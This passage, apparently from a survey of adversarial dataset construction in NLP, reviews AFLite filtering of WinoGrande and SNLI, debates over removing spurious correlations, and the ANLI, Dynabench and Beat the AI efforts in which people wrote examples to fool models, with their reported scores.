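The filter left 12,282 problems: 9,248 for training, 1,267 for development and 1,767 for testing. Sakaguchi and colleagues also released about 31,700 of the rejected problems as extra training data, so the full training set has 40,938. AFLite sometimes deleted only one of a pair of twins, and about a third of the problems in the filtered set have no twin. The missing twins weaken some of the protection against word associations that the format was meant to provide.

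AFLite rejected a pair of sentences in which a monkey loves playing with the balls but ignores the blocks because he finds "them" exciting in one sentence and dull in the other. The pleasant word goes with the thing he loves and the unpleasant word with the thing he ignores, so a model could answer by matching tone. Counts of individual words would miss this pattern because it depends on how the words relate. Sakaguchi and colleagues call it a bias, but a person would also answer by reasoning that the monkey loves what he finds exciting. AFLite kept a pair in which Robert wakes up at 9:00 and Samuel at 6:00, so "he" has less time to get ready for school in one sentence and more time in the other.

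The WinoGrande paper compared the embeddings of problems whose answer is the first option with those whose answer is the second. The KL divergence between the two groups, which measures how much two distributions differ, was 2.53 before filtering and 0.12 afterwards. Deleting problems at random gave 2.51, and a filter based on word counts gave 2.42. The comparison uses the same RoBERTa embeddings that AFLite used for filtering, so it shows that AFLite worked as designed but gives little evidence about what a different model might find.

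*Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) provides a more independent check. It fine-tuned RoBERTa on WinoGrande and tested it on sentences made nonsensical, either by cutting out both candidates ("doesn't fit into because it is too large") or by keeping only the clause with the pronoun. Any score above 50% suggests artifacts. The model scored 60.7% and 64.9% on the expert-written WSC, and about 53% both times on WinoGrande. The test favors WinoGrande because the dataset was filtered against RoBERTa, but the difference is large.

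### First scores and gains on other tests

Groups of three people, answering by vote, scored 94.0% on the filtered test set. After training on all 40,938 problems, RoBERTa scored 79.1% and BERT scored 64.9%. WinoGrande puts a blank where the WSC has a pronoun. Given only the text from just before the blank onwards, RoBERTa scored 50.0%, which is chance.

RoBERTa did this well on problems that classifiers using its own embeddings had failed to solve partly because it had about eight times as much training data as the version that made the embeddings. AFLite had rejected most of that data. The filtered problems made a hard test but were useless for training by themselves. In a footnote, Sakaguchi and colleagues report that RoBERTa and BERT both scored at chance when trained on only the 9,248 filtered problems, while RoBERTa got 74.7% when trained on 10,234 problems from the full training set.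 This is not surprising, because the filter keeps the problems whose answers cannot be predicted from the other problems.

Sakaguchi and colleagues then used WinoGrande to improve RoBERTa's scores on related tests, in per cent:

| Test | RoBERTa without WinoGrande | RoBERTa with WinoGrande | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSC | 83.1 | 90.1 | 96.5 |
| PDP | 86.3 | 87.5 | 92.5 |
| KnowRef | 84.2 | 85.6 | 92.0 |
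| DPR | 91.7 | 93.1 | 95.2 |
| COPA | 86.4 | 90.6 | 99.0 |

For the first three tests, the model without WinoGrande had trained on DPR, a set of 1,886 pronoun problems written by undergraduates. For DPR and COPA, it had trained on the test's own training data, and the other model had trained on WinoGrande first. COPA requires identifying the causes and effects of events. This is quite a different task, and Sakaguchi and colleagues took the gain on COPA as a sign that common sense had transferred. The size of that gain is uncertain, though, because they could not reproduce the public leaderboard's figure for RoBERTa on COPA.

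The WinoGrande paper also warned that the gains should be taken "with a grain of salt", because they might show how common dataset biases are in the older tests rather than an improvement in the model's common sense. It left the relative contribution of each to later research. The gains are also hard to credit to filtering, because WinoGrande's full training set is more than twenty times the size of DPR, and more than three quarters of it consists of problems that AFLite had rejected. The transfer results are evidence that a lot of varied, human-written problems helped RoBERTa, but not that adversarial selection did.

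### Filtering SNLI and ImageNet

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, gave AFLite a formal objective and tried it on existing datasets. Let Φ be the embeddings, S a subset of the data and M a family of classifiers. They define the representation bias as

R(Φ, S, M) = E_T [accuracy on T of a classifier from M trained on S \ T]

where T is a random held-out part of S. The goal is to find the subset, of at least some minimum size, that makes R as small as possible. When all the held-out parts have the same size, R is equal to the average of the examples' predictability scores, so deleting the examples with the highest scores is an obvious way to lower it. But each deletion changes the other scores, and finding the best subset would mean searching an exponential number of them. AFLite is a greedy approximation.

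"Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases" tested whether AFLite removes the right examples, using artificial data in which a curved boundary separates two classes. In 75% of the points, added features let a linear classifier find the class by a shortcut. On the clearest version of the data, filtering reduced the linear classifier's accuracy from 83.5% to 50.7%, while the accuracy of a model that can learn curved boundaries fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%.

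For SNLI, they filtered with RoBERTa embeddings until 92,000 of the 550,000 training examples were left, and they tested on similarly filtered data. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| | Original SNLI | Random 92,000 training examples | Filtered SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 88.3 | 62.6 |
| BERT | 91.3 | 87.6 | 57.0 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 70.4 | 48.5 |
| People | 88.1 | 88.1 | 77.8 |

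The smaller training set explains only about four points of RoBERTa's 30-point drop. Filtering with embeddings from weaker models also made the test harder. With embeddings from ESIM, the older NLI network, RoBERTa's score fell to 78.9%. Filtering also lowered RoBERTa's score from above 90% to 66.2% on MultiNLI and to 77.7% on QNLI, a version of SQuAD that asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

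Human accuracy on SNLI also fell, by ten points, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may remove examples that are genuinely easy. It may also concentrate doubtful labels, because a wrong label is hard to predict from other examples. In one pair that survived, the premise describes an older gentleman speaking at a podium and the hypothesis is "A man giving a speech". The official label is neutral, though many people would call it entailment. Part of RoBERTa's drop probably comes from items like this.

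The out-of-domain tests are better evidence about robustness, because the filter did not choose their questions. For these tests, Le Bras and colleagues used a milder filter that kept 182,000 examples. Their most striking result was on HANS, a set of NLI items that tests whether models wrongly assume that a hypothesis follows whenever all its words appear in the premise. A model that assumes this would conclude from "The doctor was paid by the actor" that the doctor paid the actor. The table shows percentage accuracy on HANS items where the hypothesis does not follow.

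| How the hypothesis relates to the premise | All 550,000 | Random 182,000 | Filtered 182,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuses its words | 88.4 | 56.6 | 94.1 |
| Copies an unbroken stretch of it | 28.2 | 19.6 | 46.3 |
| Copies a complete grammatical unit | 21.7 | 13.8 | 38.5 |

The model trained on the filtered third of SNLI outscored the model trained on the full set on all three, although the last figure had a standard deviation of 15 points across runs. On two other collections of diagnostic items, the two models scored within three points of each other in every category, and neither was consistently ahead. After both were fine-tuned further on Adversarial NLI, which people wrote to fool a model, the model first trained on the filtered data scored 6.6, 0.8 and 2.7 points higher on the dataset's three rounds. These are single runs, without a random subset for comparison.

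HANS scores are also hard to interpret. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) found that a RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI got 56.2% on the non-entailed HANS items, but 93.6% on MultiNLI's own non-entailed items with heavy word overlap. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, so a low score may reflect unfamiliar grammar as much as a reliance on shared words. The gain from filtering is real, but it may not come entirely from reducing that reliance.

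The results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, were weaker. When Le Bras and colleagues kept only the hardest 40% of the images, the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a strong image classifier, fell from 84.4% to 63.5%. It scored 78.8% when trained on a random 40% and tested on ordinary images. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong, the model scored 20.6% after training on all of ImageNet, 8.5% after training on the random 40%, and 10.4% after training on the filtered 40%. Filtering therefore recovered only a small part of the accuracy lost by training on fewer images.

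### Is it possible, or desirable, to remove every correlation?

AFLite deletes predictable examples, which raises the question of what correlations a dataset should not contain. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) give the strictest answer in *Competency Problems*. They argue that in a problem that tests language understanding, no single feature should carry any information about the label, so for every word xᵢ, p(y | xᵢ) should be the same for every label y. Even "amazing" should not count as evidence that a film review is positive, because a competent reader knows that it can follow "not" or be sarcastic.

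They then show why data that people write will not meet this standard. Suppose there are two labels, and a writer rejects examples that have a given word and label 0 with probability r, starting again each time. The probability of label 1 given the word is then 1/(2 − r). With r = 0.1 this is about 0.526 instead of 0.5, and collecting more data in the same way doesn't reduce the bias but makes it easier to detect. The test statistic is z = (p̂ − 0.5) / √(0.25/n), where p̂ is the observed share of label 1 and n here is the number of times the word occurs. A share of 0.526 gives a z of about 1.7 at 1,000 occurrences, which could be chance, and about 5.3 at 10,000, which is too large to be chance. In SNLI this test flags even words like "for" and "to", which go with the neutral label.

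Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, accept that any word can mislead a model and argue that balancing is therefore hopeless. Their toy dataset has four reviews, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Every word occurs once with each label, so the dataset is balanced, but a model can still memorise the word pairs and then get "not very good" wrong. Balancing the pairs too would leave nothing to learn. In general, a dataset balanced for every combination of words up to the length of its longest text contains no signal. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that filtering with ever stronger models moves datasets toward this point, and they don't know whether there is a useful level of filtering short of it. Filtering seems to have gone too far in WinoGrande, where RoBERTa learned nothing useful from the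 9,248 filtered training problems.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also think that removing all such correlations would be a mistake. People leave most of what they mean unsaid, and readers fill the gaps with default assumptions, for example that someone who receives a gift is happy or that an elephant is taller than a zebra. These assumptions have exceptions, so they are spurious by the strict standard, but a model without them would understand less. Schwartz and Stanovsky would not want a model to fall back on social stereotypes, however. Rather than remove all correlations, they would prefer training data with more negation, sarcasm and metaphor, models that can decline to answer, and less fine-tuning on large datasets.

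Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, shows how unnatural language would be if no part of a sentence correlated with its label. He considers reviews made up of a subject, a verb that may be negated and an adjective, such as "the pizza wasn't disappointing". For none of the three parts to carry information about the sentiment, reviewers would have to like every dish equally, and exactly half of the good reviews and half of the bad ones would have to contain a negation. A larger grammar would require more such conditions. He concludes that researchers can identify which correlations are a threat only by knowing the task.

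Joshi and colleagues divide these features into two kinds. Some, such as a film director's name, are irrelevant, since changing the name doesn't change the sentiment. Others, such as "not", are necessary but not sufficient, because removing the word usually changes the label but its presence doesn't determine it. After balancing the labels, they trained RoBERTa on examples with a feature and tested it on examples without the feature. Accuracy hardly changed for an irrelevant feature (two exclamation marks added to some hypotheses) but dropped a lot for a necessary one (heavy word overlap). Erasing the overlap from the model's internal representation also hurt its accuracy, but erasing the exclamation marks did not. AFLite can't make this distinction because its scores measure only how predictable an example is.

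### What defenders of filtering can answer

Schwartz and Stanovsky concede that filtering removes some shortcuts, improves generalization and makes training more efficient. They dispute the idea that it could remove all shortcuts, but a defender of AFLite doesn't have to believe that. AFLite has a threshold and a minimum dataset size that limit how much it removes, and Le Bras and colleagues kept more examples when they wanted a model to generalize than when they wanted a hard test. The gains on HANS came from the milder filtering.

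Gardner and colleagues found it "somewhat unsatisfying" to discard a whole example because of one biased feature, and pointed out that a word as strongly tied to one label as "nobody" is in SNLI could disappear from the data. But they also ran their test on a subset of SNLI selected by a related method, which keeps examples on which a model's predictions fluctuate during training. Although the method was not given any words to look for, the subset had far fewer word artifacts than a random sample of the same size, including fewer of the mild ones spread over many common words.

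The argument about default knowledge applies much more to training data than to tests. Leaving happy gift recipients out of a test does not stop a model from learning about them elsewhere, although the test will then understate how often the model is right in ordinary cases. WinoGrande already has a filtered test set and a mostly unfiltered training set. Elazar and colleagues would go further and use it only for testing. They argue that there are too many commonsense facts for any training set to cover, and they found that very large increases in training data brought only small improvements. A high score after fine-tuning on 40,000 similar problems is therefore weak evidence of what a model knew beforehand.

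## Adversarial NLI and Dynabench: people write examples to fool a model (2019–2022)

AFLite can only select from existing examples. For Adversarial NLI (ANLI), released in 2019, Nie and colleagues had people write new examples to fool a live model. They ran three rounds and trained a stronger model after each one, a procedure known as dynamic adversarial data collection (DADC). Emily Dinan, a co-author, had recently used a similar loop to make a dialogue-safety classifier harder to fool.

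Nie and colleagues wanted a benchmark that would last. GLUE, a popular collection of language tasks, had needed a harder successor soon after BERT appeared. If models came to score near the maximum on ANLI, the researchers could collect another round of examples.

### How an example enters ANLI

The steps below follow one example from the second round. Its context is a Wikipedia passage that defines a melee weapon as one used in hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons, which act at a distance.

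1. A worker on Mechanical Turk receives the passage and a target label, in this case contradiction. The worker has to write a hypothesis that is "definitely incorrect" given the passage and that the model will label wrongly.
2. The model labels each hypothesis as soon as the worker submits it, and the worker sees the probability it gave to each label. If the model is right, the worker tries again with the same passage and label, up to ten times (five in the first round).
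3. The hypothesis that worked was "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", which the model labelled as entailment. Nie and colleagues publish only the successful hypothesis, but the median in this round was four attempts. The worker also explains why the model may have failed.
4. Two other workers check the label. Here one chose contradiction and the other neutral, so a third worker decided, and chose contradiction. If two checkers agree on a different label from the writer's, theirs replaces it. If nobody agrees, the researchers discard the example.
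5. At the end of the round, the researchers train a new model on the old and new data together, and the next round starts with new passages.

Workers earned a bonus for each error that the checkers confirmed, and pay rose as the rounds became harder.

### The three rounds

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary model | BERT-Large | Several RoBERTa models | Several RoBERTa models |
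| Its training data | SNLI, MultiNLI | Also FEVER and round 1 | Also round 2 |
| Passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech, how-to articles and others |
| Training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Development and test examples | 1,000 each | 1,000 each | 1,200 each |
| Model disagreed with the writer | 29.68% | 16.59% | 17.47% |
| Verified model errors | 18.33% | 8.07% | 8.60% |

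FEVER is a fact-checking dataset that pairs claims with evidence. From round 2, the interface picked one of several RoBERTa models at random for each attempt, so that workers could not exploit the quirks of a single model.

The verified error rate more than halved after round 1, but the adversary also changed from BERT to RoBERTa, so the drop can't be attributed to retraining alone. Rounds 2 and 3 are a better comparison because both used RoBERTa, and the round 3 models differed mainly in having also trained on the round 2 examples. On Wikipedia passages, the verified error rate fell from 8.07% to 6.92%, and the median number of attempts rose from four to five. This is probably the most direct evidence in the ANLI paper that training on adversarial examples makes a model harder to fool. The improvement is small, though, and attributing it to training assumes that the workers and passages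 were comparable in both rounds.

In the later rounds, checkers did not confirm about half of the model's apparent errors. In round 2, the model disagreed with the writer on 16.59% of hypotheses, but the checkers confirmed the writer's label on only 8.07% of all hypotheses. In round 1, they confirmed the writer's label in about 62% of the disagreements. When a model makes fewer mistakes, writers' mistakes and debatable labels account for a larger share of the disagreements. Any method that selects for model failure has this problem, and AFLite had no human check after filtering to catch it.

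The development and test sets contain only verified model errors, because Nie and colleagues wanted a test on which current models fail. The BERT model from round 1 therefore scores 0% on the round 1 test. Workers fooled it with only 18.33% of their hypotheses, so the score doesn't estimate how often BERT is wrong about such passages. The RoBERTa models from rounds 2 and 3 scored above zero on their own rounds, at 19.3% and 20.4%, because each example had to fool only one of several models. Both scores are well below the 33% that guessing would get. Nie and colleagues infer that the workers had found weaknesses common to RoBERTa models rather than accidents of one training run.

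The training sets also include the failed attempts, which the model labelled as the writer intended and nobody else checked. Based on the error rates in the table, these make up roughly 85% of ANLI's 162,865 training examples. Nie and colleagues compared equal amounts of failed attempts and verified errors, and found the verified errors much more useful for training. In the later rounds, training on failed attempts gave accuracy no better than chance.

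### What training on ANLI changed

The table shows accuracy in per cent. MultiNLI has two development sets, one with the same kinds of text as its training data (matched) and one with other kinds (mismatched). "Standard" means training on SNLI and MultiNLI, and "with ANLI" means adding FEVER and all three ANLI rounds.

| Model and training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All ANLI | SNLI | MultiNLI matched | MultiNLI mismatched |
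|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, standard | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 19.8 | 91.3 | 86.7 | 86.4 |
| BERT, with ANLI | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 | 49.3 | 90.4 | 86.0 | 85.8 |
| RoBERTa, standard | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 31.1 | 92.6 | 90.8 | 90.6 |
| RoBERTa, with ANLI | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 53.7 | 92.6 | 91.0 | 90.6 |
| XLNet, with ANLI | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 55.1 | 91.8 | 89.6 | 89.4 |

RoBERTa gained more than 22 points on the ANLI test. It also gained 0.2 points on one half of MultiNLI and nothing on the other standard tests, while BERT lost 0.6 to 0.9 points on every standard test. The SNLI test has 10,000 pairs, which gives a standard error of about a quarter of a point, so RoBERTa's changes on the standard tests are too small to distinguish from zero.

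The abstract nevertheless credits training on ANLI with state-of-the-art results on several popular NLI tests. A RoBERTa model trained on everything except round 3 did set records, with 92.9% on SNLI (previously 91.6%) and 91.0% on matched MultiNLI (previously 90.2%, from the RoBERTa paper). But Nie and colleagues' RoBERTa trained on only SNLI and MultiNLI had already beaten the old records, with 92.6% and 90.8%. At most 0.3 points of the 1.3-point gain on SNLI, and 0.2 points of the 0.8-point gain on MultiNLI, can have come from the new data.

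Nie and colleagues also argue that adversarial data is more efficient than ordinary data. In one test they replaced about 163,000 of the 943,000 examples in SNLI and MultiNLI with the ANLI training set. RoBERTa's scores on the three ANLI development sets rose by 9 to 25 points, and its scores on SNLI and MultiNLI changed by at most 0.1 points. These results don't establish that the adversary model caused the gain, because ANLI also has longer passages and different subject matter. Researchers later ran controlled trials to separate these effects.

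Training on earlier rounds helped BERT a little on round 3, but most of its gain came from training on round 3 itself. It scored 28.8% on the round 3 test after standard training, 29.3% when round 1 was added, 33.4% with rounds 1 and 2, and 46.1% once round 3 was included. These scores are not low by construction, because BERT was not the model workers were trying to fool in round 3. The comparison is still somewhat harsh, because workers chose the round 3 examples to fool models that had already been trained on the earlier rounds.

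Adding ANLI to RoBERTa's training data had mixed effects on another research group's stress tests, each built by rule to target one known weakness. Accuracy rose from 62.1% to 80.6% on numerical reasoning and by four to five points on antonyms. It rose by at most 0.3 points on negation and fell by about half a point on word overlap, although Nie and colleagues list both among the tests that benefited most. RoBERTa was the only model they tested with and without ANLI.

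### Clues that remained in the hypotheses

ANLI has some annotation artifacts, even though its writers saw a model's answers and would have struggled to fool a model that could guess the label from the hypothesis alone. When Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on only the hypotheses from SNLI and MultiNLI, it scored close to chance on all three rounds of ANLI. When they added hypotheses from ANLI to the training data, it scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8%.

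The second set of scores is above chance, so ANLI's hypotheses also contain clues to their labels. On rounds 2 and 3, the RoBERTa model that read both the passage and the hypothesis scored only 2.6 and 1.6 points higher than the one that read the hypothesis alone. Nie and colleagues conclude that the test sets were too difficult for the best models of the time to improve on a guess from the hypothesis. That seems right, but it also means that half or more of the improvement on these rounds could have come from learning how ANLI's writers phrase hypotheses for each label.

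They had planned for this by reserving some writers for the test set, so the training data contained no examples by these "exclusive" writers. RoBERTa with all the training data scored 49.7% on their examples and 53.7% on the whole test, and BERT scored 44.2% and 49.3%. Nie and colleagues call the difference negligible. However, with standard training alone, both models had scored almost the same on the exclusive writers' examples as on the whole test (31.4% and 31.1% for RoBERTa). The gap appeared only after training on ANLI, which suggests that the models did learn some habits of the writers in the training set.

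### The kinds of reasoning that fooled the models

In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) had a linguist spend several hundred hours labelling all 3,200 development examples by the kinds of reasoning needed to answer correctly, to find out what the workers had exploited. An example can have several labels, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

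| Kind of reasoning | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical (dates, ages, counting) | 40.8 | 38.5 | 20.3 |
| Basic (negation, comparison, synonyms, idioms) | 31.4 | 41.2 | 50.2 |
| Reference (who or what a word refers to) | 24.5 | 29.4 | 27.5 |
| Tricky (reordered syntax, implied meaning, wordplay) | 29.5 | 29.1 | 25.6 |
| Reasoning from outside facts or plausibility | 58.4 | 62.7 | 63.9 |

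A second linguist labelled 200 of the examples, and the two agreed 92% of the time on these broad categories and 75% on finer ones. These rates are slightly inflated because cases where neither linguist used a given label count as agreement.

The share of numerical examples halved in round 3. Williams and colleagues suggest that models trained on earlier rounds had improved at numbers, so workers had less success with them. They also note that Wikipedia articles tend to open with dates, and that round 3 also drew on other kinds of text. Their breakdown by type of text supports the second explanation. Across all rounds, 39.7% of the Wikipedia examples involve numbers, against 17.2% for news and 3.5% for fiction. For the Wikipedia figure to be that high, about 40% of the 200 Wikipedia examples in round 3 must involve numbers, about the same share as in round 1. So although the adversary made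 fewer errors on Wikipedia passages by round 3, numbers still accounted for as large a share of them.

Of the five kinds of examples, the round 3 RoBERTa model did worst on those that depend on reference, giving the correct label an average probability of 0.41, and best on numerical ones, where the average was 0.52. Williams and colleagues also report that different models make similar mistakes, but part of that analysis is hard to trust. The predictions of XLNet and several other models correlated negatively with the correct labels, even though an XLNet that Nie and colleagues trained on the same datasets beat RoBERTa on the ANLI test.

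Some of the examples that fooled the model have labels that are subtle or go out of date. One passage mentions the 1978 film *Toolbox Murders* and its 2004 remake, and the hypothesis is "Toolbox Murders is both 41 years old and 15 years old". The label is entailment, which was correct in 2019 but no longer is. In another example, Greg gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing, and the hypothesis is that he gave some of it. The label is contradiction, because "some" usually implies "not all", but a logician would say that giving all of it includes giving some. The linguist disagreed with only 2% to 3% of the labels, and found several defensible answers for about another 3% of the examples.

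### Dynabench

Collecting ANLI required software that could show a worker a model's answer within moments. In September 2020, the AI research group at Facebook (now Meta) released Dynabench, a public platform that did this for any model and several tasks. The launch post, Meta AI's *Dynabench*, described the platform as "in essence a scientific experiment" to see whether researchers could measure models better and make faster progress. The group hoped for a "virtuous cycle" in which people would find a model's errors, developers would train a better model on them, and people would then find the new model's errors.

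In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) justify collecting adversarial examples by arguing that average performance is much less interesting than worst-case performance, which matters when a system works with people in critical settings. They measure progress with the validated model error rate (vMER), the number of model errors that other people have confirmed divided by the number of examples collected. A better model should have a lower rate, but the rate also depends on the writers' skill, their pay and how many attempts they get, and they warn against comparing it across tasks.

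The platform started with four tasks:

| Task | What the model does | Rounds | Examples | vMER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | Labels a hypothesis, as in ANLI | 4 | 170,294 | 33.24% |
| Question answering | Marks the answer in a passage, as in SQuAD | 2 | 36,406 | 33.74% |
| Sentiment analysis | Labels a text positive, negative or neutral | 3 | 19,975 | 35.00% |
| Hate speech detection | Decides whether a text is hateful | 4 | 41,255 | 43.90% |

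Kiela and colleagues take these error rates as clear evidence that language tasks are far from solved. But their NLI figure is hard to reconcile with the 9.52% verified error rate that Nie and colleagues reported for the three rounds of ANLI, which make up all but about 1,000 of the 170,294 examples. Even if every remaining example had fooled the model, the overall rate would be only about 10%, so the two papers must use different ways of counting. Even an error rate of one third on these examples would not show how often models fail on ordinary inputs, because people wrote the examples to cause errors.

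For NLI, the team had begun a fourth round against two models of different design, so that the data would not fit one model too closely. For question answering, a model's answer counted as wrong if it shared too few words with the worker's answer. The first round of question-answering data came from a study led by Max Bartolo of University College London, in which workers wrote questions to fool three models of increasing strength. Against the stronger models, workers took longer to come up with a valid example, and people did worse at answering the resulting questions.

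It was not hard to fool a sentiment analysis model, even though many researchers considered the task solved. *Dynamic Benchmarks* gives an example that the Dynabench model wrongly labeled as positive: "People who say this pizza is delicious are wonderfully deluded." The sentiment team also tested two ways to get varied examples from workers. Some workers wrote from scratch, and others edited a sentence from a real review. Those who edited mostly made substantial changes, and their sentences were more linguistically diverse.

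For hate speech, the team hired and trained analysts instead of using crowd workers. The first model was trained on 470,000 hateful and abusive statements. In later rounds, analysts also rewrote about half of the entries, making the smallest change that flipped the label, which helps a model learn the boundary between labels. The final model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate suite of diagnostic tests, and beat the models that HateCheck's creators had tried. The HateCheck items weren't chosen to suit or defeat this model, so this result is stronger evidence of robustness than a falling error rate. But it doesn't show how much of the effect came from writing examples to fool a model and how much came from adding 41,000 carefully written examples.

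### Objections that the Dynabench team raised

Kiela and colleagues devote a section of their paper to objections and concede several, including that writing to fool a model can produce unnatural text with too many rare cases. Bartolo's study had found that training only on adversarial questions made a model worse at ordinary ones, while training on both kinds did not. Kiela and colleagues propose mixing adversarial data with ordinary data, ideally data that occurs naturally, in both training and testing.

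Writers may also concentrate on one weakness at a time, so that a model improves on the newest one but forgets how to handle the last. Kiela and colleagues propose testing on every past round, perhaps with more weight on recent ones. ANLI showed little sign of forgetting, since RoBERTa's score on round 1 kept rising as later rounds were added to its training data. But every model had trained on all the earlier rounds, and training only on the newest data might give a different result.

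They have a weaker answer to the objection that a test built against today's models may not suit future ones. They call it "a very valid criticism" and reply that several good models together are probably close enough to stand in for future ones, though they can offer no guarantee. RoBERTa's results on HellaSwag give reason for doubt, since it did far better than BERT, the model HellaSwag was built to defeat. ANLI seemed likely to stay difficult for longer. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters, scored barely above chance on it when given a few examples. Williams and colleagues thought that doing better might take radically new ideas, but later language models did much better.

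Cost is the other problem. The dataset builders estimated that writing and validating an example cost about $0.50 for SNLI, $0.64 for MultiNLI and close to $1.00 for ANLI. The ANLI estimate is plausible because in round 2 workers wrote about twelve hypotheses for every verified error. The cost should rise as models become harder to fool. Kiela and colleagues call paying more a research bet that each example will be worth more and that the benchmark will last longer.

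*Dynabench* emphasizes how far models trail people, but *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) notes that most of the platform's tasks reported no human performance. An exception was a task with questions about images, where models scored far below people. Without a human score, it is hard to tell how much of a low model score reflects unclear questions or disputable labels. Validation helps, but agreement between a writer and two checkers does not independently test how well people do.

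### From four tasks to a general testing service

Over the next two years the platform increasingly tested models as well as collecting data. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) had developers upload the models themselves, and the platform ran them and computed the scores. This made it possible to test old models on new rounds and removed the need to trust developers' own numbers. Leaderboards ranked models by a "Dynascore" that combines accuracy with speed, memory use, fairness and robustness, using weights that each user can change.

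A high Dynascore relative to other models can hide poor task performance, as happened on a question-answering leaderboard. A dummy program that always returned the whole passage as its answer had an F1 of only 5.99, but its Dynascore was 17.07 because it was very fast and scored above 90 for both fairness and robustness. The best model had an F1 of 82.66 and a Dynascore of 49.74, so the dummy had about 7% of that model's F1 but 34% of its Dynascore.

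Adding a task still took months of programming. Dynatask, which Facebook AI (2021) announced in September 2021, reduced the work to writing a short configuration file. Once an administrator approves a proposed task, the researcher lists its input and output types and its metrics. The software then builds the leaderboard, the system for uploading models, and the pages where people write and check examples. The researcher finds and pays the workers.

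Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues (2022), in *Dynatask*, report that Dynabench by then had 24 tasks, including private ones, and had collected 559,229 examples from 5,595 crowd workers in 38 rounds. Some of the newer tasks did not involve fooling a model. A machine translation competition covering more than 10,000 language pairs used the platform to run the entries and host its leaderboard, but collected no data there. In an image-labelling task, entrants submitted training data, and the platform trained a model on that data and scored the model.

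### The move to MLCommons

The image-labelling task belonged to DataPerf, a project of MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for its MLPerf tests of hardware speed. MLCommons later took over Dynabench, and Facebook Research's old *dynabench* code repository now links contributors to a new one there. When MLCommons announced a working group for the platform, it said it wanted Dynabench to do for machine-learning software what MLPerf had done for hardware. According to the announcement, Dynabench had more than 1,800 registered users and had launched in 2018, two years before Facebook's launch post.

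In March 2023, *Data-centric ML benchmarking* (Mattson and Paritosh, 2023) presented DataPerf's challenges, which shifted the emphasis further towards dataset quality in general. MLCommons then merged DataPerf and Dynabench into a single working group on data-centric machine learning, with adversarial collection as one of several methods.

In January 2026, the web page of MLCommons' *Data-centric ML* working group still listed Dynabench as the group's platform. The group planned to add three tasks a year and improve the platform for experiments with large language models, and one of its goals was to find "a sustainable funding model." These plans are weak evidence of how much researchers were using Dynabench. According to the page, the group's key scientific question is whether progress is faster when people and models collect data together than when researchers build fixed datasets, which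 Kiela and colleagues had adopted as their guiding hypothesis in 2021.

Some of the people involved have brought the approach to commercial model development. Bartolo co-leads the Dynabench work at MLCommons and leads the team behind Cohere's Command language models. According to MLCommons' *Data-centric ML Research Working Group*, his Cohere team works on both adversarial robustness and overall capabilities.

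## Whether adversarially written examples make better training data (2020–2022)

The ANLI experiments did not show how much of RoBERTa's gain came from using examples written to fool a model. Between 2020 and 2022, several groups ran more controlled comparisons. They trained one copy of a model on adversarial examples and another on the same number of ordinary examples, then tested both on data from other sources.

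### Three adversaries of increasing strength

For *Beat the AI* (2020), Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues collected the questions that Dynabench later used to start its question-answering task. Their three adversary models, all trained on SQuAD, were BiDAF (which predates BERT), BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large. A worker read a SQuAD passage, wrote a question and highlighted the answer. If the model's answer overlapped with the worker's by an F1 above 40%, the model won and the worker tried again. Each adversary's dataset contains only questions that beat the model, with 10,000 for training and 1,000 each for development and testing. Workers beat BiDAF 59.4% of the time, BERT 47.1% and RoBERTa 44.0%.

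Some of these questions were hard only for one training run. When Bartolo and colleagues retrained BERT on the same data with different random seeds, it answered an average of 18.9% of the BERT test questions exactly, while the original BERT had, by construction, answered none.

For a fair comparison, they took 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions on the same passages as the adversarial ones. They then trained RoBERTa on each set separately and tested it on six kinds of question. Natural Questions consists of real search queries with answers in Wikipedia, and DROP is a reading test with many questions that require counting or comparing. The F1 scores were:

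| 10,000 training questions | SQuAD | Natural Questions | DROP | Against BiDAF | Against BERT | Against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (SQuAD) | 82.8 | 62.8 | 39.4 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 |
| Written against BiDAF | 80.0 | 66.9 | 55.4 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 |
| Written against BERT | 75.1 | 63.6 | 52.6 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 |
| Written against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 61.6 | 51.2 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 |

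Every adversarial training set improved RoBERTa on every adversarial test, by 3 to 19 points. Questions written against BiDAF, the weakest model, were nearly as useful on the RoBERTa test as questions written against RoBERTa itself, so the data remained useful when a stronger model arrived. However, BiDAF scored lower on the BiDAF test after training on questions it had answered incorrectly (11.6) than after training on ordinary questions (15.7).

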